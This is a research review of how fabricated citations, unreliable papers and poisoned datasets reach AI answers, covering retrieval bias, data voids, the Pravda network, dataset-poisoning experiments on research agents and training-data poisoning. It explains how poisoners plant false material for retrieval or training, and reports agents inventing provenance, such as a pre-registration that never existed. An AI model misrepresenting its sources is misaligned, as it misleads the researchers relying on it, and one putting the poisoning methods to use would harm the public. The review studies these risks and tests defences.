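Software may fail to find a cited work that exists. More than half of the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' program flagged were valid, and another fifth pointed to websites and other non-academic sources.

Dutch journalists and researchers had even more false alarms when they examined 136,471 publications from Dutch universities since 2023, as Veerbeek describes in *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles*. They searched for the references in several databases, then on the web, and finally checked by hand every paper with at least two references still missing. Fewer than one in ten of the references they checked by hand turned out not to exist. The rest included works from before the internet, translated titles, chapters behind paywalls and articles listed as forthcoming.

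The investigators also left out references in which only the title was wrong and the authors, journal, volume and pages were all correct. The team contacted some of the citing authors and found that these errors, though they look typical of chatbots, often came from reference-management software or another technical fault. After all exclusions, 748 non-existent references remained, in 208 journal articles. That is about one article in 550, rising to one in 200 in the most recent period. The true figure is probably higher, because the team didn't check papers with only one missing reference.

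An audit for fabricated references can be completely wrong. In the first version of a preprint, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys on language models couldn't be traced. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, then checked the papers' source files and found that none of the 939 citations flagged as phantoms was fabricated. One fault was that the program read some of the text after a DOI as part of it, which made valid identifiers look broken. The program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

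The second audit found 13 fabricated references, 0.14% of those İlter could check. Nine were chimeras, which combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two had the real work's correct arXiv number, so they would pass a check that tests only whether an identifier exists, like the first step of the Dutch investigation.

Faults like İlter's distort the estimate by Zhao and colleagues less, because a program that misreads references at a steady rate would also misread them in papers from before 2023, and subtracting the baseline removes those errors. Audits that report every missing reference as fabricated make no such correction. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking programs on 104 references, 71 of them real, and the programs wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real ones. The most sensitive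 program caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged half of the real ones. The test used only three documents, so the exact numbers mean little.

*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) reports that Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found at least two probably fabricated references in about one in twenty papers at two leading conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. It also warns that a real but poorly indexed work can get the same score as an invented one, which is a reason to be wary of the highest counts.

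| Audit | Papers | Affected papers | Did people check the cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 1 in 277 | To estimate precision |
| Veerbeek | Dutch university articles, most recent period | 1 in 200 | Yes, all |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1 in 62 | Yes, all |
| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | Four computing conferences, 2025 | 1 in 27 | Yes, all |
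| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | 1 in 20 (two or more references) | Automated |

The audits differ in field, date and definition, so their rates would be expected to differ too. But Xu and colleagues and Russinovich and colleagues both covered NeurIPS and USENIX Security, and their results are still several times apart. The true rate for these conferences is uncertain by at least that much. The increase over time is more certain, because teams with very different methods found it, including those that checked every case by hand. Badalova and Mayr note that the organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language processing, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks.

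### Citing a real but unreliable paper

Neither the programs nor the human checkers in these audits would flag a citation of the migraine paper, because it has a title, a DOI and a file that anyone can open. When a cited work does not exist, a model has no text to retrieve, and the claim attributed to the work appears only in the papers that cite it.

A reference to a nonexistent work can come to match a real document, because someone can write a paper to fit the title. One reference in the high-performance computing study led to nothing at the place cited, but a document with that exact title was on ResearchGate. It had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. The uploader had posted it on the day of the conference's submission deadline and has since added 40 similar papers. The reference now leads to an existing document, whoever was behind it.

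ResearchGate doesn't verify who opens a profile, and *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* mentions Larry, a cat who became the most cited cat in the world. A paper mill could exploit the same weakness. Google Scholar lists almost any PDF with the right layout, so whoever uploaded the migraine paper could give it ten citations by posting ten more documents that cite it. In most of the cases above, index entries for works that nobody wrote result from carelessness, but it is just as easy to inflate a citation count on purpose.

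The third premise therefore holds in part. Authors are citing non-existent works in rising numbers, and referees let most of these references through. Google Scholar has entries for some of the non-existent titles. There is much less direct evidence that researchers cite AI-generated papers. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that other articles and systematic reviews already cite some of the fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit. Topaz's interview describes other papers citing the articles that contain the fabricated references, not the references themselves.

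A reference to a work that doesn't exist is, however, good but indirect evidence that an author cites works without opening them. Such an author wouldn't notice when a paper that does exist reports a trial that never took place. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of 75 AI users said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. For these authors, the migraine paper is a greater danger than an invented title, because searching for it would only confirm that it exists.

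The migraine paper is obscure, so a model is unlikely to suggest it from memory. Models suggesting references from memory tend to suggest work by well-known authors, and Zhao and colleagues found signs of the same preference among the real works cited in papers that also cited invented ones. The migraine paper is more likely to come up when a tool searches an index, where a close match to the question can matter more than fame.

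## How search and retrieval bring unreliable papers into AI answers

The fourth premise is that language models retrieve unsupported papers and repeat their claims. The migraine paper may now be in a repository, an index and a few reference lists. How likely it is to reach an AI answer through search depends largely on how many other papers address the same question.

### From a question to a cited answer

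Search software can match papers to a question by their words or by their meaning. A keyword search gives rare words more weight. One common weight is the inverse document frequency, which Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, define as follows:

IDF(t) = log(N / (1 + df(t)))

N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(t) is the number that contain the word t. In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7 (using natural logarithms), while a herb's Latin name that occurs in only 100 has a weight of about 9.2. If someone asks about the herb by name, papers that mention it will outrank almost everything else.

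A search by meaning uses encoders, which are models that turn a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The score of a document d for a question q is the inner product of their vectors:

s(q, d) = ⟨h_q(q), h_d(d)⟩

Here h_q and h_d are the encoders for questions and documents. The software calculates the score by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Suppose the question's vector is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). A paper with the vector (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94, while one with (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) scores 0.30. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers.

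Similarity scores don't depend on whether a trial took place. A search service can add other signals, such as citation counts or retraction notices, but a paper about the herb and disease in the user's question scores well on similarity even if its author invented every patient. The service then gives passages from the top few papers to the model, which cites them in its answer.

The wording of a question can also tilt the search towards positive results. Someone who asks whether an extract prevents migraine is describing the result a successful trial would report. According to *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), such a question often resembles a supporting abstract more closely than the record of a failed trial, which may use different language. Authors are also less likely to mention negative findings in the title or abstract, which many searches rely on.

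The model can add its own bias when it summarises what it receives. Chauhan cites a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee in which models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of cases. To show how such biases compound, Chauhan multiplies a factor of 1.4 for retrieval by 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated evaluation, which gives about 2.18. These factors are rounded guesses based on related research, and nobody has measured them in a working system.

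### One bad paper among forty, or three among four

Suppose an assistant retrieves five documents for each question. One user asks about a common migraine drug, which has 40 papers about it, one of them fabricated. Another asks about the herbal extract, which has only four. Three of those are fabricated, perhaps because the uploader of the migraine paper added two more. The extract is a data void, a subject with so little written about it that a few documents dominate any search.

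If all the papers on a subject match the question equally well, so that their order is random, the two searches turn out very differently:

| | Common drug | Herbal extract |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the subject | 40 | 4 |
| Fabricated papers | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that a fabricated paper is among the five retrieved | 12.5% | 100% |
| Average number of fabricated papers retrieved | 0.125 | 3 |

The assistant retrieves all four papers on the extract and fills the fifth place with a less relevant one, such as a paper on another herb. Three of the four papers on the extract support the false claim, so a model that goes by the majority will repeat it.

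The order isn't really random, and an uploader could write a paper that closely matches likely questions. For the common drug, that would raise the fabricated paper's chance of being retrieved from 12.5% towards 100%, but the other four papers retrieved would still be honest. Without matching questions this way, the uploader would need about 59 fabricated papers against the 39 honest ones to fill three of the five places on average.

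A specific question can also lead to a data void within a well-studied subject. Researchers have published a great deal on migraine, but perhaps nothing on whether a given extract prevents it in teenagers who also take a particular antidepressant.

### Retracted papers in search results

Retracted papers are a useful test of whether retrieval can filter out unreliable work, because the journal has already announced the problem. The retraction notice helps only if the index records it and the search tool passes it on to the model.

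Scholarly databases often mark retracted papers correctly. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex listed 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. A tool that draws on OpenAlex could therefore exclude nearly all of them, or at least warn the user.

Researchers still cite these papers after they are retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) also reports that 212 of the 397 were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction. The total was 2,210 citations, but a single paper received 637 and the median was one. Some of the citing authors may have been criticising the retracted work. The study's researchers tried to find out, but their check on the method failed, mainly because publishers' websites blocked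 the software reading the articles. A model that retrieves one of the citing papers might repeat the retracted finding without receiving the retracted paper or its label.

Models can't be relied on to identify retracted papers from training alone. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) without web access. The models rarely identified retracted articles, even high-profile ones, and rarely mislabeled sound articles as retracted. Web versions of such models can look up an article's status, so the result applies only to offline use. An assistant that retrieves a paper's abstract without its retraction notice is similarly unlikely to recognize the retraction unless it runs a second search.

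Excluding retracted papers protects users only from errors that someone has already found and reported. Even a perfect check for retractions would miss the migraine paper, which no journal published.

### Whether search favours machine-written text

Machine-written papers could have an advantage if search software ranks text in their style higher. Several studies have found that it does, an effect researchers call source bias. In the standard test, a language model rewrites each passage in a collection without changing its meaning. Researchers mix the originals with the rewrites, run a set of questions and record which version ranks higher.

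Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original finding and investigated where the preference comes from. Developers often train search models in two stages, first on large amounts of unlabelled text and then on questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant, often from a dataset called MS MARCO. Earlier studies had tested only finished models. Xion and Nejdl compared models before and after the second stage on SciFact, a set of scientific abstracts, and NQ320K, a set of general questions.

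| Search model | Test set | Human version of the right passage came first | Machine version came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, before second stage | SciFact | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| Contriever, after second stage | SciFact | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| Contriever, before second stage | NQ320K | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Contriever, after second stage | NQ320K | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| E5, before second stage | SciFact | 5.3% | 20.3% |
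| E5, after second stage | SciFact | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| E5, before second stage | NQ320K | 33.2% | 19.7% |
| E5, after second stage | NQ320K | 26.1% | 35.1% |

For the remaining questions, the top result was a wrong passage. Before the second stage, Contriever ranked human text higher, while the kind of text E5 ranked higher depended on the test set. Afterwards, both models ranked machine text higher on both sets, so the preference isn't built into this kind of search. When Xion and Nejdl trained models on machine-written passages instead, the preference for machine text became pronounced.

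Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a larger test of 13 search models on 14 datasets. The five models trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Results for general-purpose models were mixed. GTE favoured machine text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12.

The size of the effect varied a lot. Among the five label-trained models, machine-written versions took between 51% and 53% of the top five places on SciFact, after weighting for rank, and between 57% and 67% on a set of questions about Covid-19. A preference like this might move a paper that would have ranked sixth into the top five, but probably not one that would have ranked fiftieth.

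Researchers still disagree about why search models rank machine-written text higher. An earlier explanation was that the models favor text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next word is easy to predict, as machine text usually is. Xion and Nejdl tested this with a measure of perplexity built from the search models themselves, and it agreed with relevance hardly better than chance. Huang and colleagues found that passages people had labeled as relevant tended to have lower perplexity than the rest, so a search model trained on those labels could learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. But in their data, the correlation between perplexity and a document's score was very weak, between -0.02 and -0.03. Perplexity is probably only a small part of what the models learn from the labels.

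*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) cites earlier work finding that keyword search does not consistently favor AI-generated or human-written text. Developers can reduce the bias in search by meaning. Huang and colleagues did so by choosing training examples more carefully and by removing part of each document's vector in a finished model.

Source bias seems a minor problem for the scholarly record. In these experiments both versions of a passage said the same thing, so the results show a preference for a style, not for false claims. A genuine paper polished by a chatbot would benefit as much as a fabricated one. Since most recent biomedical papers show signs of AI-assisted writing, the migraine paper would mostly compete with papers that have the same advantage.

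### From poisoned collections to open repositories

A poisoner has to get false material retrieved for the right question and then get the model to accept it. Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG (2025) is an early and well-known study of such attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual name for answering from retrieved documents. These attacks assume that the poisoner knows which collection the system searches and can add text to it. That is realistic for a public wiki or an open repository, but much less so for a company's internal files.

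*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) does not assume that the poisoner knows where the system will look. It studies AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by choosing their own searches, downloading files and running code. In its scenario, someone alters a genuine open dataset to support a false conclusion and uploads it to a public platform with a misleading description. An honest scientist later asks an agent to research the subject, and the agent finds the altered data on its own. The scientist then publishes a false result that looks like an independent finding.

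The attack needs no fake papers, unlike the earlier test with the invented disease bixonimania. It also needs no hidden instructions to the agent or access to the scientist's computer.

The researchers chose five topics:

- immigration and fertility rates in Europe
- discrimination in hiring
- police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia
- the safety of self-driving cars compared with human drivers in California
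- the effect of using generative AI on people's motivation for later tasks

For each topic they made two altered datasets, one that contradicted the conclusion supported by the genuine data and one that exaggerated it. Only one version was online at a time. They tested three agents, each running its developer's own model: Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

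In each run, an agent received one of three requests on a topic. The first was a single neutral sentence, the second added some guidance on method, and the third asked for a critical analysis that considered possible bias. None of the requests mentioned a dataset. One researcher altered the data, and another wrote the requests independently. Three agents, five topics, two aims and three requests made 90 combinations, each repeated five times, for a total of 450 runs.

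### How often the agents used the altered data

The agents retrieved the altered dataset in 379 of 450 runs (84.22%). In 223 runs (49.56%), they included the false pattern in their findings without a caveat or any sign of suspicion. In another 9.78% of runs, they included it but expressed some doubt about the data. Gyevnár and colleagues describe the 223 runs as having misleading conclusions, but under their scoring rule, a run could also count if only its reported statistics were false.

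The agents noticed a problem in only 27 runs (6%). In 23 of these, they attributed it to honest error, such as a weak method. They recognised deliberate manipulation in the other four.

The false pattern reached the findings about as often when it exaggerated the genuine result (58% of runs) as when it contradicted it (60%), a difference well within chance. Contradicting the result may have raised no more suspicion than exaggerating it because researchers still dispute some of these topics, so either answer could seem plausible to an agent.

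| Agent | False pattern in findings, no caveat | Problem noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |

The rate also varied by topic, from 36% for self-driving cars to 69% for motivation and AI. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that agents resist more when the request raises doubts about the data, as some of the requests on self-driving cars did. The question about motivation is new and has little settled research, so it is the closest of the five topics to a data void.

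A more critical request reduced false conclusions, but rarely because agents found the data suspicious. With the one-sentence request, agents retrieved the altered data in 91% of runs and drew a false conclusion in 61%. With the most critical request, these figures fell to 77% and 27%, while the detection rate rose only from 3% to 6%. The longer request mostly led agents to search differently, or to drop the dataset because it didn't suit the method they had chosen.

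Some agents made the altered data look more reliable than its own description did. One wrote that the study behind it had been pre-registered, meaning that its plan had been published in advance, but no such plan existed. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper on the genuine dataset also cited the altered one. Retrieving more sources didn't always correct the error. When agents retrieved both versions, they sometimes criticised the genuine data and accepted the altered copy, because the copy's description alleged faults in the original.

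Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the runs. One of the researchers scored a random tenth by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed well (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

### What a provenance audit prevented

Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two defences in another 450 runs, using the one-sentence request throughout. The first defence was an instruction to behave like an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The second added an audit of each dataset's provenance. Before using a dataset, the agent had to

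- look for credible papers that cite it
- check its downloads, stars and similar signs of use
- run simple statistics to find impossible or strange values
- compare it with other datasets on the subject
- consider whether someone might have manipulated it.

| Condition | Altered data used | False pattern reached the findings | Problem noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request only | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
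| With careful-scientist instruction | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| With instruction and audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

With the careful-scientist instruction, 16.67% of runs still had false findings without any caveat, compared with none of the 150 audited runs. The instruction mostly made agents add warnings to results they still based on the altered data, while the audit often stopped them from using the data at all. The false pattern still reached the findings in 13 of the audited runs, but always with a caveat or some expression of suspicion.

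The audit also advised against using a genuine dataset in three cases. All three datasets had real statistical oddities, so these were understandable mistakes.

Gyevnár and colleagues found that the comparison with other datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by the search for strange values. The agent gave the rating itself after considering the five checks, so the analysis shows which checks influenced the agent most, but not which would catch the most manipulated data if used alone. The comparison would probably be least useful in a data void, where there may be no other dataset to compare with.

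Signs of popularity are easier to fake. According to the researchers, three of the four platforms in the experiment include uploaders' own downloads in their download counts. A poisoner who knew about the audit could inflate the count in advance, but the experiment didn't include anyone who tried to do so.

The study is least realistic in how its agents found the altered datasets. To avoid spreading false data, Gyevnár and colleagues kept these datasets in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. Their own search tool gave the agents access to the repositories and made them look public. They also told the agents to use this tool before searching the wider web, which may have made the agents more likely to look for datasets. In spot checks without that instruction, the agents still searched for data, and the tool's results also included many genuine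 datasets. But an ordinary agent on the open web might search elsewhere first or never reach the altered copy.

The 49.56% therefore measures how susceptible agents were under these conditions. It doesn't mean that half of AI-assisted research uses manipulated data, and the researchers say the scenario has not yet been observed. All five topics are social or technological questions on which opinion is divided, and all the data came in tables. Agents might be harder to mislead about well-established physics, or easier to mislead with data too specialised for simple checks.

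The result most relevant to the migraine paper is that 59% of the 379 runs in which agents retrieved the altered data ended with false findings and no caveat. These agents could run code and examine the whole dataset. An assistant with only the abstract of an invented trial has much less information to examine.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

The best-known real case of suspected poisoning through search involves news, not science. The Pravda network is a group of Kremlin-linked websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. It had 150 domains and had published about 3.6 million articles, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as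 disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

NewsGuard saw this as evidence of "LLM grooming", in which someone floods the web with falsehoods so that language models will pick them up through search or training. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* Chatbots may cite the network when hardly anyone else has written about a claim, whether or not the network's operators meant to influence chatbots.

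To compare the two explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions in April 2025. Three questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Five were about obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories, and five came from NewsGuard. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in each of two cities, which gave 416 answers.

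Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. None of the 96 answers to the three well-known questions cited one, so all 34 came from the other 320 answers. The chatbot used the site to support the falsehood in only four of them. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions, and conclude that data voids are the better explanation.

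They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it. The last criticism seems inconsistent with The Decoder's breakdown, which puts the two kinds of answer in separate categories. The choice of questions matters more, because if chatbots fail mainly on obscure claims, a tester can get almost any failure rate by changing how many of them the test includes.

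The results support the role of data voids, but they don't rule out targeting. A campaign aimed at chatbots would also succeed mostly on obscure subjects, because on other subjects its articles would compete with better sources. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this one did, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered it. An article in Lawfare gives more weight to deliberate corruption of AI systems. The two explanations are compatible, since someone could write a false article to get it into chatbots' answers and succeed because of a data void.

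GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, only on claims that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. These rates can't be compared directly with the 5% from 2025, because GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it included a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers.

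Mistral's answers also varied. When GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, some answers presented the capture as fact, some attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry with or without a warning, and at least one reported no evidence for it. A user who asked only once would not see this variation. Claude searched the web in two ways, and only one produced citations, so its links didn't always show what it had read.

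GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and in one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim didn't fall, possibly because other sites had already repeated the claims. There were 10 such answers without the block and 13 with it, too few to show a real difference.

According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about the claims of a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly refuted them. Demos warns of "RAG poisoning", in which someone places false material on sites that look trustworthy so that chatbots will retrieve it. A scholarly repository would suit this purpose well because a deposit there comes with a DOI and the layout of a research paper.

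The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which complicates the data-void explanation. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these sources, far behind openly Russian state media and institutions.

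If hostile sources appear most often on well-covered topics, a shortage of articles can't fully explain why assistants cite them. The language of the question clearly matters too, because Russian state media may supply much of the Russian-language coverage of a topic that is well documented in English or Latvian. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found that the answers were generally factual, so citing a hostile source doesn't mean that the assistant repeated a falsehood. Citations of hostile sources didn't increase before the election, so the researchers blamed the assistants' choice of sources more than a coordinated campaign.

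Scholarly search may have similar gaps between languages. Someone who asks about the extract in a language with little medical research online could get the migraine paper, even if good trials exist in English. This could happen even if nobody aimed the paper at chatbots. But someone who wanted to mislead chatbots would have good reason to choose an extract that nobody had studied.

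## What training on contaminated papers does to a model

A developer may train a model on the migraine paper even if no search tool ever returns it, and the model may then learn that the extract prevents migraine. The fifth premise is that this happens. Bad training text can make a model produce less varied output, learn a falsehood, or pick up a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Discussions of the premise often mix up these three effects, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

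### How a paper gets into a training corpus

Developers take most of their training text from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public collection of millions of gigabytes of web pages. Crawlers are likely to reach the migraine paper's page on Zenodo, since Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge count crawlers and AI-related systems among the site's heaviest visitors. A crawler that did would collect at least the title and description. The full text could enter the training data through an open collection built from a scholarly index, such as Common Corpus. Developers can also license articles from a publisher, which might bring in paper-mill products from the publisher's journals but not a Zenodo deposit.

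Raw web text is full of duplicates and junk, so developers filter it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained *Hubble*, a set of open models for studying memorization, on DCLM, a filtered version of Common Crawl. DCLM's makers removed repeated text with a Bloom filter, a compact record of what a program has already seen, and used a model to choose which documents to keep. They wanted models trained on the remaining text to do better on a set of representative tasks. Such filtering would remove fabricated trials only if they looked like low-quality text or made results on those tasks worse. Removing duplicates would remove identical copies of the migraine paper, but not a later article that restates its result in other words.

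Anyone can download an open corpus and count the scholarly papers in it, but the training data of commercial models is much harder to check. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr write in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025) that OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data, and that copyright takedowns have hampered attempts to reconstruct some of it. Meta has published token totals for its Llama models, from 1.4 trillion for the first to 15 trillion for the third, but these don't show whether a particular paper was included. For most commercial models, outsiders don't know what share of the corpus is scholarly text or which repositories it came from. If the migraine paper has 5,000 tokens, it would make up one part in three billion of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

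### Loss of variety

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less.

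Rare cases disappear first because a sample can miss them. If one article in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, a random sample of 100 articles has about a 90% chance of not mentioning it at all. A model trained only on that sample has no information about the disease to reproduce in its own output.

The same loss appears in a simple mathematical model. Take a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², where the variance measures how widely the values spread. Draw M numbers from it, x₁ to x_M, calculate their mean x̄ and their variance s², and keep only those two results. The next generation draws M new numbers from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and so on. The variance of the first sample is

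s² = (1/M) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/M) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right equals σ². The second equals σ²/M, because the mean of M independent draws has that variance. One round of fitting therefore leaves an expected variance of σ²(1 − 1/M), a factor that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, also give for a first fit to real data. Each later round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after n rounds

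E[σ²ₙ] = σ²(1 − 1/M)ⁿ

After 100 rounds (n = 100), about 37% of the variance is left when the sample size M is 100, and 99% is left when M is 10,000, so larger samples greatly slow the loss.

Statisticians often divide by M − 1 instead of M to correct this shrinkage, and Shumailov and colleagues do so in their theorem. The expected variance then stays at σ², but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance in almost every run still shrinks to zero. Both can be true because a few runs with very large variances keep the average at σ². For example, suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but a run that gets one of each keeps only 75% of its variance.

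Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, and trained the next model on the replacement. They repeated this over several generations. Performance got worse, and later models produced some text that the first would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

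### Whether data are replaced or accumulate

Developers are unlikely to throw away all human text and train only on the last model's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with adding each model's output to the existing text. They trained series of small language models, using children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a stand-in for real data. Test error rose when each model's output replaced the earlier text, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it.

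They also proved a bound on the error for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is one unit and each new dataset replaces the last, every generation adds another unit. If the data accumulate in equal batches, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, and its noise adds about 1/i² of a unit. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 units.

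| Data for the next model | Error added by generation i | Total after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output, always the same amount | 1 | 100 |
| Only the latest model's output, in growing amounts | 1/i | About 5.2 |
| All earlier data plus the latest model's output | 1/i² | About 1.6 |

In an experiment with images of faces, error still rose with accumulation, though slowly. The generated faces kept broad features but lost details such as glasses.

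Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that accumulation fits practice better and that developers can easily avoid the most dramatic kinds of collapse. Two of the four authors also worked on the accumulation study, so this isn't an independent assessment. But their review of 28 papers found eight definitions of collapse, which explains part of the dispute. In one case, a model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues still regard the loss of rare data as a real threat.

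Other results are less reassuring. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who argue that accumulating data only delays collapse, and a result in which collapse still occurs when developers mix real and synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds that when each dataset replaces the last, variance persists only if the datasets grow faster than linearly.

Turgeman and Tirer studied a situation closer to web crawling, in which each new batch contains some human data but nobody can tell which. For the bell-curve model, they proved that the estimates approach the truth exactly when this sum grows without limit:

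Σ (1 − αₜ) · nₜ / Nₜ₊₁

Here nₜ is the size of the batch added in round t, αₜ is the machine-generated share of that batch, and Nₜ₊₁ is the total amount of data afterwards. Each term is the share of the whole collection that is both new and real. If the batches are equal in size, a constant 1% of real data in each is enough, but a real share that falls in proportion to 1/t is not. The mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is machine-generated, but very slowly if nearly all of it is.

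This is encouraging for scholarly text. A report of a real trial adds new data even if AI polished the prose, so Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate that 89% of recent biomedical papers show signs of AI doesn't mean that a model produced 89% of the information. But a corpus can keep all its variety and still contain the migraine paper. Collapse would matter in that paper's case mainly because the few honest sentences about an obscure herb are the kind of text that disappears first.

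### Medical falsehoods in a small share of the text

Alber and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) tested whether models learn false medical claims from a large corpus. They used The Pile, a public training dataset with more than 14 million references to their chosen topics. According to TechSpot, they had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and inserted it into copies of the dataset. At first they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on a topic. Models trained on these copies produced more harmful content on the targeted subjects and on medical subjects they had not targeted.

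The team then reduced the dose to 0.001% of the training data. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* puts this at one million tokens out of 100 billion, spread over 2,000 articles. Harmful completions still rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. These figures don't contradict each other, because the 4.8% is an increase and the 7% is a share of the answers. But we can't judge the effect of the dose from the 7% without knowing the error rate of a model trained on the unaltered data.

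Models also make mistakes that no document taught them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training data had none. When its researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one of their birthdays, it gave three different wrong dates. A chatbot that recommends the herbal extract may therefore never have seen the migraine paper. Alber and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the training data themselves. (NYU Langone, the team's institution, also names GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets, but outsiders cannot rewrite the data behind GPT-4.)

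The altered models did as well as the others on standard benchmarks. Developers who choose filters by their effect on benchmark scores may therefore fail to screen out the false articles.

A single migraine paper is much less contaminated text than 2,000 articles. If the effect depends on the share of the corpus, 0.001% of 15 trillion tokens is 150 million tokens, or 300,000 articles of the same length. If it depends on the number of articles instead, 2,000 might be enough in a corpus of any size.

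### The path of a nonsense phrase

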